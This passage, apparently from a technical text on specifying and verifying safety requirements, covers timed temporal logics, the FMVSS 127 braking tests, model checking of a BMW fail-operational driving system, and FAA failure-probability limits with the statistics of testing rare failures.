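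*Real-Time Specification Patterns and Tools* (Abid, Dal Zilio and Le Botlan, 2013) automates this construction. It provides ready-made patterns such as "A leads to first B within I", where I is a time interval. Each pattern comes with an observer, a small timed model that runs alongside the system. When a deadline passes without a response, the observer produces an event called Error. For a rule like the braking rule, the tool only has to check that Error never happens. The observers contain explicit priorities for events that fall exactly on a deadline.

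The clock complicates some kinds of check more than others. A monitor needs to store only one more number, but its verdict can be delayed by up to 4 seconds. If the log ends 2 seconds after a detection with the car still moving, the monitor can't reach a verdict.

The extra variable multiplies the number of states an exhaustive search may have to check. A clock that ticks every tenth of a second has 41 readings from 0 to 4 seconds, plus "off", so there may be up to 42 times as many states. With ticks of a hundredth of a second, the factor is 402. Three deadline rules with separate tenth-of-a-second clocks could multiply the states by $42^3 = 74{,}088$. These are upper limits because many combinations never occur. For example, a car with working brakes is never moving at 15 m/s when the clock reads 3.9 seconds.

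### Exact times and undecidability

The braking rule needs only one clock because its time window opens immediately. Suppose a lamp must instead flash between 3 and 4 seconds after each signal. If signals arrive at 0 and 1 seconds, a flash at 3.2 seconds is in time for the first but too early for the second, so the monitor must track both. A limited number of clocks is still enough, because one flash can serve all the signals that arrived within a one-second span. But if the flash must come exactly 4 seconds after the signal, each signal needs its own flash and its own clock. When time is dense, meaning that there is always another moment between any two, any number of signals can arrive in those 4 seconds, so no fixed number of clocks is enough.

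Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes only the order of events. In 1990, Koymans added time intervals to its operators, producing metric temporal logic (MTL). Logicians soon found that checking whether a system satisfies an MTL formula is undecidable over dense time, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

No algorithm can decide every formula that uses exact delays, because exact delays let a formula copy information. A formula can require that every event has a partner exactly one second later, and that every later event has a partner exactly one second earlier. The pattern of events in one second then reappears in the next. A second of dense time can hold any number of events, so it can encode a computer's entire memory. A few more clauses can make the next second encode the memory after one step of a program. An algorithm that could decide every such formula could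 therefore decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Alur, Feder and Henzinger showed that MTL becomes decidable if formulas may not use exact times. Their logic, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), is MTL without intervals that consist of a single point. If "exactly one second later" becomes "between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds later", one event can be matched with many, so the copy is no longer exact. *Temporal logics*, a set of online course notes, gives the undecidability of MTL as the motive for this restriction. The braking rule has the window $[0,4]$, so it can be written in MITL.

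Maler and Ničković introduced STL. *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties* (Ničković, 2008), a thesis that Maler supervised, defines it as MITL with numerical conditions on real-valued signals. The thesis also translates MTL formulas with bounded time windows into timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. The translation assumes that signals change only a limited number of times per second, so one second cannot hold unlimited information.

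These results concern proofs about every run of a system made of discrete events and clocks. A requirement with an exact time is easy to check on a single log, since a monitor only has to look up that moment. For systems with continuous states, such as a car with a real-valued speed, Fainekos and Pappas note that model checking is undecidable in most cases. Checking even a plain speed limit can be undecidable, so a proof about a car may be impossible with or without a deadline. Ničković says he turned to monitoring because continuous systems are difficult to verify, and he tried his monitors on simulations of memory chips.

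### The measured cost of a deadline

Abid and colleagues describe the general algorithms for timed logics as very complex and time-consuming, even where the logics are decidable. They use observers to avoid these algorithms. They tested a model of railcars that carry passengers between four terminals, with the requirement that a car be ready within 15 seconds of a passenger's request. Generating all the states of the model took 310 milliseconds and 400 kB of memory. Checking the 15-second requirement took 450 milliseconds and 780 kB, roughly the same as checking that a car eventually comes, with no time limit.

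A larger model, of a protocol for exchanging flight information between aircraft and ground stations, had about 120,000 states. The tool checked the model's 22 requirements, four of which had deadlines, in under five minutes.

In other benchmarks, Abid and colleagues often found that checking a timed pattern took computation of the same order of magnitude as checking its untimed version. The exception is when the times in the requirement are very different from those in the system, such as a requirement measured in minutes for a system that repeats every few milliseconds. A one-millisecond cycle repeats 60,000 times in a minute, and the checker may have to track the clock through every repetition. Braking software that reads its sensors every few hundredths of a second and has a 4-second deadline falls between the easy cases and this one.

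Abid and colleagues' results suggest that a deadline is a small addition to a system that a tool can already search exhaustively. The evidence is limited, though. They call their experiments modest in size, and their models contain events and delays but no equations of motion.

### The American emergency braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 is a real rule for the same task. It covers automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks in the United States. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires the car to warn the driver and brake by itself so that it does not hit a test mannequin, but sets no time within which the car must stop.

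The 4-second figure only sets where each pedestrian test starts, which is the distance from which the car would reach the mannequin in 4.0 seconds if neither changed speed. The driver does not touch the brake, and the run ends when the car stops, the mannequin is out of its path, or the two touch. If the mannequin is walking ahead of the car, the run also ends when the car slows to below walking pace. The pass criterion is that the car never touches the mannequin, which can be judged from single states.

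| Pedestrian test | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day; also dark if heading for the middle of the car's front |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child crossing from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

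Neither the STL formula nor the standard implies the other. At 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, the test with a standing adult starts 60 m away. If the car that brakes at 4 m/s² detects the mannequin at that point, it stops after about 36 m and passes easily, but breaks the 4-second rule. The car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 26.25 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the car hits her at about 31 km/h but still stops within 4 seconds.

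The test with the child shows how loose a 4-second deadline can be. The parked cars may stand as little as 2.2 m sideways from the path of the test car's centre, so a child walking at 5 km/h can come into view only about 1.6 seconds before reaching that path.

The formula also requires a stop only when the car detects someone. A car with a dead camera detects nobody, so it satisfies the formula on every drive, with a robustness of $+\infty$. The same car would fail the standard, which refers to a physical mannequin.

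The formula also allows needless braking, because it only specifies when a vehicle must stop. The standard limits such braking in two further tests. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and in both it must not brake more than 0.25 g harder than the driver's own braking would. Needless braking is a real danger. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article from the American trucking press, reports 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle on the road. Some of them came to a full stop in the travel lane.

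The track tests omit many driving conditions. They take place on a dry, straight, nearly level surface with high grip, without rain or fog, and with clean sensors. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux and darkness tests at most 0.2 lux, so dusk and most street lighting are not tested. No test includes a child at night, an adult crossing from the left at night, or a cyclist. The braking system must work at speeds of up to 73 km/h when a pedestrian is ahead, but the pedestrian tests only go up to 65 km/h.

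Even within these limits, the car must pass at every speed in the range, but each run tests only one speed of the tester's choice. Track testing of this kind is a form of falsification, with far fewer runs than a simulator allows.

The standard was not yet binding on carmakers in late 2026. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. A carmakers' trade association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month. NHTSA had amended the standard in November 2024 to correct an error in the test with the parked cars, but denied most of the changes that petitioners had asked for (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*,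 2024).

On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move the compliance date for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The extension sounds settled in the headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the proposal is open to public comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The agency cited preliminary tests in which model year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the change "an unnecessary delay" in a statement that Perez (2026) quotes in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

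## Mode-switching rules in a vehicle as requirements on order and eventual response

Some cars can drive themselves while the driver looks away from the road. If a part fails, the driver needs time to react, so the car has to keep driving on backup components until the driver takes over or the car has braked to a stop. Software called the arbitration logic decides which components are in charge. Many of its rules concern the order of events, such as "after a fault, stay in fallback mode until the driver takes over".

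Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, describe how they checked the arbitration logic of such a car. They used the open-source model checker NuSMV, which searches a mathematical model of a system for runs that violate a formula. Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, cover the same project from a safety engineering perspective and identify the car as a BMW.

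The car has a primary and a backup set of control units, with duplicate brakes and steering. Schmid and colleagues model the arbitration logic as seven small state machines, each with states such as Init, Ready, Active and Passive. When all of them report Ready and the driver requests automated driving, the primary ones become Active. If one fails, it becomes Passive, and the others must react so that the car enters the correct one of three fallback modes. They select the mode jointly, each using the messages it receives or stops receiving. The seven machines have 30 states in total, which gives more than 6,000 combinations.

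The rules come partly from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Schmid and colleagues list six safety goals. One requires the logic to activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds of a failure, and another prohibits automated driving from starting before the components signal that they are ready. Fritzsch and colleagues turned such goals and the system's functional specification into 38 formulas. Some cover activation, deactivation, freedom from deadlock and the permitted order of modes. Others specify which mode the car must reach after a particular failure or pair of failures.

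### Two rules in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as an endless sequence of states. It has STL's "always", "eventually" and "until" operators without the time windows, and adds "next" ($X$), which refers to the following state.

Let $f$ be true at the moment when the system registers a fault, $b$ while the car is in fallback mode, and $d$ at the moment when the driver takes over. The fallback rule is then

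$$\Box\bigl(f \Rightarrow (b\;\mathcal{W}\;d)\bigr).$$

The operator $\mathcal{W}$, read "unless", requires $b$ to hold until $d$ happens, or forever if $d$ never happens. Replacing it with $\mathcal{U}$ would also require the driver to take over eventually. A car whose driver had fainted would then violate the rule, however well the arbitration logic worked. The English word "until" can mean either operator.

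The second rule is that every request is eventually served:

$$\Box(r \Rightarrow \Diamond s).$$

Here $r$ could be the driver's request for automated driving and $s$ the car's response, which is either to start automated driving or to report that it is unavailable.

LTL has no clock, but if a model advances in fixed time steps, a formula can express a time limit as a number of steps. Each step in Fritzsch and colleagues' model represents 10 milliseconds, so a limit of 200 milliseconds is 20 steps.

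### What it takes to refute each rule

A sequence of four states can violate the fallback rule. The car drives normally, registers a fault and enters fallback mode, stays there for one more step, and then returns to normal mode even though the driver has not taken over. No later event can undo this violation, so the four states are a bad prefix.

The second rule is a liveness property. Only an infinite run in which the response never comes can violate it, so no finite log can show a violation.

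In a model with finitely many states, however, an endless violation always has a short description. Suppose a run contains a request that is never answered. Because the run is endless and the number of states is finite, the run must visit some state at least twice after the request. The stretch between those two visits is a loop that contains no answer, and the model can repeat it for ever. A counterexample therefore consists of a path to the loop and the loop itself.

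### Searching a model for a bad cycle

Merz's *An introduction to model checking* describes the standard way to find such loops. A toy controller with three states can illustrate the method. From Idle, the controller can stay idle or receive a request and move to Waiting. From Waiting, it can keep waiting or move to Served. From Served, it returns to Idle.

1. **Negate the formula.** A run violates the rule if at some moment there is a request and from then on there is never an answer, which is $\Diamond(r \wedge \Box\neg s)$.
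2. **Build an automaton that accepts exactly the violating runs.** A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an endless run and accepts it if the machine can pass through an accepting location infinitely often. Two locations, A and B, are enough here. The automaton starts in A and can stay there whatever it reads. When it reads a state with an unanswered request, it may also move to B, which amounts to guessing that this request will never be served. It stays in B as long as there is no answer and gets stuck if one comes. B is the accepting location.
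3. **Combine the automaton with the model.** Each state of the combination pairs a state of the controller with a location of the automaton, and both move at the same time.
4. **Search for a reachable cycle that passes through an accepting location.**

Starting from Idle and A, the search finds five pairs:

| Pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| Idle, A | Idle, A; Waiting, A |
| Waiting, A | Waiting, A; Waiting, B; Served, A; Served, B |
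| Served, A | Idle, A |
| Waiting, B | Waiting, B; Served, B |
| Served, B | None, because the automaton is stuck |

The pair "Waiting, B" can follow itself, and B is accepting, so the search has found a bad cycle. In the counterexample, the controller receives a request and waits forever. If we remove the controller's option to keep waiting, no cycle passes through B, which proves the rule for all of the controller's infinitely many runs.

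A real checker can create the pairs as it searches instead of building them all in advance. Merz describes an algorithm by Courcoubetis and co-workers that does this with a depth-first search. Whenever this search backs out of an accepting pair, a second search looks for a path that leads back to that pair.

A loop in the model need not be a defect in the real system, because models often allow a program to stand idle forever, which a working processor would not do. To check a model of a lift, Merz has to assume weak fairness, which excludes runs in which the lift's controller could act but never does. The control units in a real car do not all act at the same instant, so Fritzsch and colleagues tried a NuSMV option that runs one unit at a time in any order. The checker similarly allowed idle periods of any length and produced many counterexamples that could not occur in the car.

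### The cost of the search

The search takes time proportional to the number of pairs, which is at most the number of states in the model times the number of locations in the automaton. For a formula of length $n$, the automaton can have $2^{O(n)}$ locations, because each location records which parts of the formula hold at that moment. The search time therefore grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula.

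*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) cites the result that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the input, and it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within that limit. A much faster method for all cases is therefore unlikely.

Merz points out that the linear factor usually causes more trouble than the exponential one, because most requirements are short and most models are huge. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Fritzsch and colleagues' model has 69 variables, which would give $2^{69}$, or about $6 \times 10^{20}$, combinations even if each variable had only two values.

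Merz's lift example shows how the model and the requirement each affect how much work verification takes. He used SPIN, another model checker, to check two simple assertions: that the lift stays within the building and that it never passes a floor where someone has called it. He then checked that every call from the first floor is eventually served.

| Floors | States, assertions | Time, assertions | States, eventual service | Time, eventual service |
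|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,151 | 0.38 s | 8,769 | 1.10 s |
| 5 | 35,721 | 1.11 s | 52,052 | 9.59 s |
| 6 | 194,556 | 9.79 s | 288,395 | 76.64 s |

With six floors, checking eventual service took about eight times as long as checking the assertions. Adding a floor had a similar effect, since checking the assertions for six floors took about as long as checking eventual service for five. The times are not fully comparable because only the eventual service check used the fairness assumption.

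### Finite searches for safety rules

Kupferman and Vardi show that checking a safety rule only requires searching for a finite path, not for cycles, because every violation has a bad prefix.

An automaton with three locations can do this for the fallback rule. It starts in "calm" and moves to "alert" when the system registers a fault and enters fallback mode. If the driver takes over, the automaton returns to "calm". If the car is not in fallback mode at some point between the fault and the driver taking over, the automaton moves to "error". The rule holds if the combined model can never reach "error". This condition is an invariant, like a speed limit, so the checker can use the same methods for both.

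Kupferman and Vardi prove that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix of a formula of length $n$ may need a doubly exponential number of locations, up to $2^{2^{O(n)}}$. Their worst case can be read as a rule about codes: after a marker, the next $k$ bits must form a code that has not appeared before. Once all $2^k$ codes have appeared, the next marker makes a violation inevitable, because no new code is left. To recognise this immediately, the automaton must record which codes have appeared, and there are $2^{2^k}$ possible sets. That is 256 sets for three-bit codes and about 4.3 billion for five-bit codes, while the length of the formula grows only with $k^2$.

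The checker can avoid this by reporting the violation a little later, once the repeated code has arrived. The automaton then only has to guess which old code will come back and store that one. It misses some bad prefixes but still detects every violating run.

Kupferman and Vardi use this idea to sort safety formulas by how clearly a violation shows itself. In the formula $\Box p$, a state without $p$ explains the whole violation. The formula

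$$\Box\bigl(p \vee (Xq \wedge X\neg q)\bigr)$$

has the same meaning, because $q$ cannot be both true and false in the next state. A state without $p$ is already a bad prefix, but the checker needs one more state to see that the alternative has failed too. For both formulas, a finite search can use an automaton no larger than the one for ordinary LTL checking. The exceptions are formulas that some runs violate without any finite stretch ever showing the full reason. Kupferman and Vardi call them "pathologically safe" and do not expect to see them often in practice. They suggest running the finite search first and testing the formula for this defect only if the search finds no violation.

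### Checking the BMW

Fritzsch and colleagues' model is about 1,500 lines long and includes 42 failure states, which cover broken control units, power cuts, dead communication buses and the loss of single connections between units. The team checked each failure alone and each ordered pair, since the correct fallback mode can depend on which failure comes first. That made $42 + 42 \times 42 = 1{,}806$ cases, and they checked each one against only the formulas relevant to it. They wrote a program to generate the cases and run NuSMV on them in parallel.

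NuSMV normally stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that can represent very large sets. In the team's first attempts, some pairs of failures made it run out of memory or run for hours until the team stopped it.

One cause was the operator O, which means "at some time in the past". The team used it to forbid the car from using two particular modes during the same automated drive:

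$$\Box\,\neg(\mathrm{O}\,m_1 \wedge \mathrm{O}\,m_2).$$

Each past condition was replaced with a variable that becomes true when the mode first becomes active and then stays true. This turned the rule into a limit on single states, which NuSMV could check quickly. The record of past modes is essential, because a formula that only forbade both modes at the same moment would accept a car that kept switching between them.

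This was still not enough, so the team used bounded model checking, which covers only runs up to a chosen number of steps. The checker translates the question of whether a violation can occur within $k$ steps into a formula of ordinary logic and passes it to a solver. With $k = 70$, each specification typically took 3 to 10 minutes. All 1,806 cases took about 30 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores.

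Seventy steps cover only 0.7 seconds of driving. The team chose this bound because the system starts up in 15 steps and should settle soon after a failure. They let failures occur only in a short period after start-up, which left time for the system to react. The check would miss a violation that first appears at step 71. Ruling this out would require a bound large enough for the model to reach every reachable state, and that bound is hard to compute.

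The bound also limits what the result shows about the rule "every request is eventually served", because a request still unanswered after 70 steps does not violate it. Merz explains that bounded checking can refute such a rule by finding a run that loops back on itself, but the path to the loop and the loop itself must both fit within the bound.

The engineers made other simplifications:

- All the control units in the model act at the same moment, whereas in the car they take turns in varying order.
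- A single module represents all the communication buses. It keeps the last message for three steps before treating the connection as lost.
- Each failure occurs at most once in a run, although it can last for any length of time.
- Two failures that overlap count the same as two that follow one another.

The last two were needed because the functional specification did not fully define how failures could combine. The team had to agree on an interpretation before they could check anything.

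Fritzsch and colleagues report no design errors, but Schmid and colleagues report that two operation modes could become active at once when a communication bus recovered from a failure with a particular timing. They call this error theoretical. The system was already in road tests, and they take the absence of other errors as a sign of its maturity. They checked 48 single failures and 2,256 ordered pairs of failures, and the pairs alone took seven days on an ordinary four-core computer.

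They argue that the usual method, failure mode and effects analysis, would have missed such an error. Engineers using it list possible failures and work out their consequences, but cannot follow the billions of sequences in which the system might change state. The model checker can, within the model's limits. Neither check covered three simultaneous failures, which ISO 26262 treats as safe unless the car's own safety concept requires otherwise.

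### A proved hierarchy of temporal rules

Rules about order and eventual response have a ranking based on theorems. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) divides them into six classes according to how often something good must happen. In the table, $p$ and $q$ can refer to the present and the past but not the future.

| Class | Basic form | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
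| Safety | $\Box p$ | Two modes are never active at once. |
| Guarantee | $\Diamond p$ | The start-up checks eventually finish. |
| Obligation | $\Box p \vee \Diamond q$ | If a fault ever occurs, the car stops at some point after the first one. |
| Response | $\Box\Diamond p$ | Every request is eventually served. |
| Persistence | $\Diamond\Box p$ | After a fault, the car eventually settles in a fallback mode for good. |
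| Reactivity | $\Box\Diamond p \vee \Diamond\Box q$ | If the bus is free infinitely often, a unit's messages get through infinitely often. |

The obligation and reactivity classes also include formulas that join several formulas of the basic form with "and". Manna and Pnueli's 1990 paper calls the response class "recurrence" because $\Box\Diamond p$ means that $p$ holds infinitely often. The rule about requests fits this form because it is equivalent to "infinitely often, no request is pending".

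The classes form a hierarchy in which the higher ones contain the lower ones. For example, "$p$ always holds" is equivalent to "infinitely often, $p$ has held at every moment so far", so every safety rule is also a response rule. Similarly, "$p$ eventually holds" is equivalent to "infinitely often, $p$ has held at some moment so far", so every guarantee rule is also a response rule.

Obligation contains safety and guarantee, and consists of exactly the rules that belong to both response and persistence. Reactivity contains all the other classes, and every LTL formula belongs to it. Manna and Pnueli prove that each higher class contains rules that the classes below it cannot express. For instance, no combination of safety and guarantee formulas can express that something happens infinitely often.

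The hierarchy overlaps with the division into safety and liveness. "The start-up checks eventually finish", for example, is both a guarantee rule and a liveness property.

An inductive invariant is enough to prove a safety rule, as it was for the speed limit. Proving that something eventually happens typically means finding a quantity that measures the distance to the goal and showing that it cannot keep decreasing for ever before the goal is reached. For a request, this quantity could be the number of tasks ahead of it in a queue.

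Manna and Pnueli also recommend using the classes as a checklist to find missing requirements. For example, an arbitration logic that never starts automated driving still satisfies the rule against two simultaneous modes. Asking whether the specification also needs a response rule would reveal the missing requirement.

A speed limit, a 4-second deadline for stopping and a ban on reaching a forbidden region all have bad prefixes, so all three belong to the safety class. The hierarchy therefore does not support the informal ranking from state limits to reachable sets. A bound on failure probability is outside the hierarchy because it is not a property of single runs.

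## One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours as a bound on probability

Parts of an aircraft will fail in service, so aviation regulators limit how often such failures may cause a disaster. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets this limit for large passenger aircraft in section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any that results from a single failure. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

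The figure for "extremely improbable" comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one accepted way to comply with the regulation. The regulation itself contains no figure. On the circular's scale, more severe effects must be rarer.

| Severity | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of | How often to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | $10^{-3}$ or less | One or more times in the life of each aircraft |
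| Major | $10^{-5}$ or less | Several times in the lives of a number of aircraft of the type |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ or less | A few times in the lives of all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ or less | Never in the lives of all aircraft of the type |

"On the order of" leaves some room. For a catastrophic condition, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit.

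The limit applies to each failure condition separately. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators made a round guess that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, $10^{-9}$ per hour.

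No single flight can satisfy or violate such a limit, and even the whole history of an aircraft type may not show whether the type meets it. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure condition with a probability of exactly $10^{-9}$ per hour still has a 9% chance of occurring at least once in that time. If its probability is ten times the limit, it has a 41% chance of never occurring.

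An accident is still evidence for the higher rate in this example, because it is about seven times as likely under that rate as under the permitted one. The FAA doesn't accept a calculation of $10^{-9}$ on its own if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### How long a test without failures must last

Suppose that a failure has probability $p$ in each hour, independently of all other hours. The chance of $n$ hours without a failure is

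$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

A tester wants a system that is only just bad enough to break the limit to have at most a small chance, $\alpha$, of passing. Setting $e^{-pn} = \alpha$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the test needs $3/p$ hours. With $p = 10^{-9}$, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

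The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. A system that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being within the limit, since that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be within the limit before the test.

By the same formula, milder limits are practical to test. For a major failure condition, with a limit of $10^{-5}$, the test takes 300,000 hours, which 100 units on a test bench could complete in about four months.

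In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued against relying on testing alone. They considered whether clever statistical methods or several independently written programs could avoid the impossibly long test times, and concluded that neither could.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by reasoning about what a tester should believe. Suppose the tester starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another and then sees $t$ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another $s$ hours is

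$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. After a year without failure, its chance of running for another billion hours is about 1 in 114,000.

### Evidence other than testing

The usual reply is that nobody certifies an aircraft from test hours alone. Designers combine parts that are each much less reliable than the whole, and the parts are easier to test. The FAA gives an example in which disaster requires two failures. One is hidden and is present 1/1,000 of the time, and the other happens once per million flight hours. If they are independent, the combined rate is

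$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}$$

per hour. By the zero-failure formula, the first number takes about 3,000 faultless checks to confirm and the second about 3 million hours. A thousand units could run for that long in about four months.

The result then depends mostly on whether the failures are independent. Suppose that one in a hundred failures of the second kind has a cause, such as a fire or a flooded equipment bay, that also disables the backup. These shared failures alone occur at a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, ten times the limit. Showing by direct testing that they occur less than once in a billion hours takes the same 3 billion hours as before.

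Butler and Finelli objected that programs written by separate teams can't be assumed to fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Physical separation can make hardware failures nearly independent, but programmers working separately can still misunderstand the same sentence in a specification.

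Prior evidence can also shorten a test. If a tester's earlier knowledge is worth $T$ faultless hours, the chance of surviving $s$ more hours after a test of $t$ hours becomes

$$\frac{T+t}{T+t+s}.$$

After a system runs for 100,000 hours in a test without failing, a tester can give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours only if they began with knowledge equivalent to 999.9 million hours of failure-free operation. The test then supplies one part in 10,000 of the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such strong prior beliefs about new software.

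The FAA doesn't ask applicants to demonstrate $10^{-9}$ by testing. It accepts in its circular that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. For errors in requirements, design and software, the FAA relies on development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and checking. The process is more rigorous when a malfunction could be more severe. The FAA applies the numerical values only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", and says that a calculation alone is generally insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable. The ban on catastrophic single failures adds protection that normally doesn't depend on an estimated failure rate.

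These arguments explain how an aircraft can be safe enough without a 3-billion-hour test, but the $10^{-9}$ figure is still not a measurement. The FAA defends it on the grounds that its overall approach, which combines numbers with backups and engineering judgement, has produced acceptable safety in service. That record is good evidence for designs that resemble older ones, but weaker evidence for a system with a new kind of component, such as a neural network that detects the runway.

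The number also depends on assumptions about how pilots behave. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. Analysts may assume that pilots respond correctly if they can recognise the warning and the workload is not excessive. Boeing made such an assumption about the 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down without a pilot's command. On one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off this software. The crews could not regain control, and 346 people died. Congress later told the FAA to require clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 circular includes this.

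### Driving as a less demanding case

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

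without a death. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would have to experience about 96 deaths.

Driverless cars had covered few miles at the time, and these distances seemed out of reach. By September 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver. In its own comparison, the company also reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect of human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

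The 127 million miles provide much weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, one would expect about 1.4 deaths over that distance, with a 25% chance of none, so even a record with no deaths would have been weak evidence. Injuries are much more common. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, for which the zero-failure test requires only 3.9 million miles.

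Pooling the miles also assumes that the system stayed the same, although its software changed many times. The national death rate includes rural roads and motorways, where taxis drive less. A tester can reduce these problems by counting only miles driven with similar software and comparing them with deaths on similar roads, but each restriction leaves fewer miles.

The death rate for human driving is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour at an average speed of 30 mph. The aviation limit for one failure condition is about 300 times stricter. A fleet of taxis might drive enough miles to test the first figure within a decade, but would need centuries at the same pace to test the second.

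### Estimating the probability by simulation

Simulated hours are cheaper than real ones. The simplest method draws $n$ sequences of disturbances from the probability model $p(\mathbf{x})$, runs the simulator on each, and divides the number of failures by $n$. If the true failure probability is $P$, the typical relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nP}}.$$

Here $nP$ is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. For $P = 10^{-6}$ that means $10^8$ runs, and for $P = 10^{-9}$ it means $10^{11}$. At one second per run, a single processor would need three years for the first and more than 3,000 years for the second. Estimating a one-in-a-million rate of harmful answers from a language model takes the same $10^8$ runs as estimating the probability of an equally rare mid-air collision.

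Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbances from another distribution, the proposal $q(\mathbf{x})$, and computes

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in F} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)},$$

where $F$ is the set of runs that fail. The weight $w_i$ is how many times more or less likely a run's disturbances are in reality than in the simulation.

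Take again the braking system that hits the pedestrian if two consecutive sensor readings out of three drop out, which has a failure probability of 0.019. Let the proposal raise the dropout rate of each reading from 0.1 to 0.5, so that each of the eight sequences has probability 0.125. The two collision sequences with exactly two losses have true probability 0.009, so their weight is $0.009/0.125 = 0.072$. The sequence with three losses has weight $0.001/0.125 = 0.008$. The average over all eight sequences is

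$$\frac{0.072 + 0.072 + 0.008}{8} = 0.019,$$

which is correct. In this example, importance sampling needs about a twentieth as many runs as plain sampling for the same accuracy.

A poor proposal can give a worse estimate than plain sampling. If the proposal never drops the third reading, the simulation can produce only one of the three collisions, and the estimate settles at 0.009 however many runs the tester adds. The formula is unbiased only if the proposal can produce every failure that can really happen.

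A proposal that makes some failures very unlikely is harder to spot. Suppose it drops the third reading with probability 0.001 and the other two with probability 0.5. A collision in which only the last two readings drop out then has a weight of 36. In 61% of tests with 1,000 runs, no collision involving the third reading appears, so the estimate is about 0.009 and the tester has no sign that anything is missing. If a single collision of weight 36 appears, the estimate jumps to about 0.045.

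### A runway detector

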